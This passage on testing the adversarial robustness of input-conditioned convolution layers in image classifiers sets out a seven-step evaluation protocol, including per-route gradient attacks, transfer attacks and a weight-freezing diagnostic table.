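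A layer that blends candidate kernels does the same amount of arithmetic for every image of a given size, as does a mixture that always runs two experts, so attacks that try to make a network do more computation don't work on either. Wei and colleagues report that AW-Net kept 80.5% accuracy under DeepSloth, one such attack, but they acknowledge that DeepSloth targets networks with several exits. AW-Net runs all its layers for every image, so the score is weak evidence of robustness.

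### A test protocol

These experiments suggest how to test a new input-conditioned layer:

1. **Train matched baselines.** One should be a static network of similar size and clean accuracy. Another should keep the dynamic network's structure but replace the generator's outputs with learned constants. All of them need the same training recipe, including any adversarial training, and several runs each.
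2. **Attack through both routes.** Use PGD with many steps and several random starts, and add AutoAttack. Then raise the limit until the attacker could replace the image completely. If accuracy doesn't fall to the level of guessing, the attack is failing and the reported robustness means little.
3. **Attack through each route alone.** For the convolution route, recompute the generated weights at every step but treat them as constants in the gradient. For the generator route, do the reverse. If a router makes hard choices, use a smooth approximation of them when calculating the gradient. Always test the resulting images on the complete, unmodified network.
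4. **Attack without the network's gradients.** Use a search that sees only the outputs and has a generous number of attempts. Also try images built to fool other networks, including dynamic ones. Haque and Yang found that attacks transferred better from early-exit networks to static ones than in the opposite direction.
5. **Combine the attacks image by image.** An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack with the same limit. For the dynamic ResNet-18 of Sun and colleagues, this would lower the result from 28.16% to 2.6% or less.
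6. **Test natural corruptions.** Report the loss from each network's own clean accuracy as well as the final score, since a network that starts two points ahead may finish two points ahead without being any more robust.
7. **Freeze the generated weights.** Run the clean image and save the weights that every layer generates. Then run the attacked image with those saved weights, and afterwards do the opposite.

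The last step separates the two routes by their effect on the output, whereas the third separates them by how the attacker finds the perturbation. It gives four accuracies:

| | Clean image as data | Attacked image as data |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights from the clean image** | Clean accuracy | Damage through the convolution route |
| **Weights from the attacked image** | Damage through the generator route | Accuracy under attack |

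If accuracy is low in the upper right cell, the network has the same weakness as a static one, and adversarial training is the natural remedy. If it is low in the lower left, the generated weights are changing too much, and the designer can limit how quickly the generator responds or change its input. Freezing is only a diagnostic, because it requires the clean version of an attacked image, which is not available when the network is in use.
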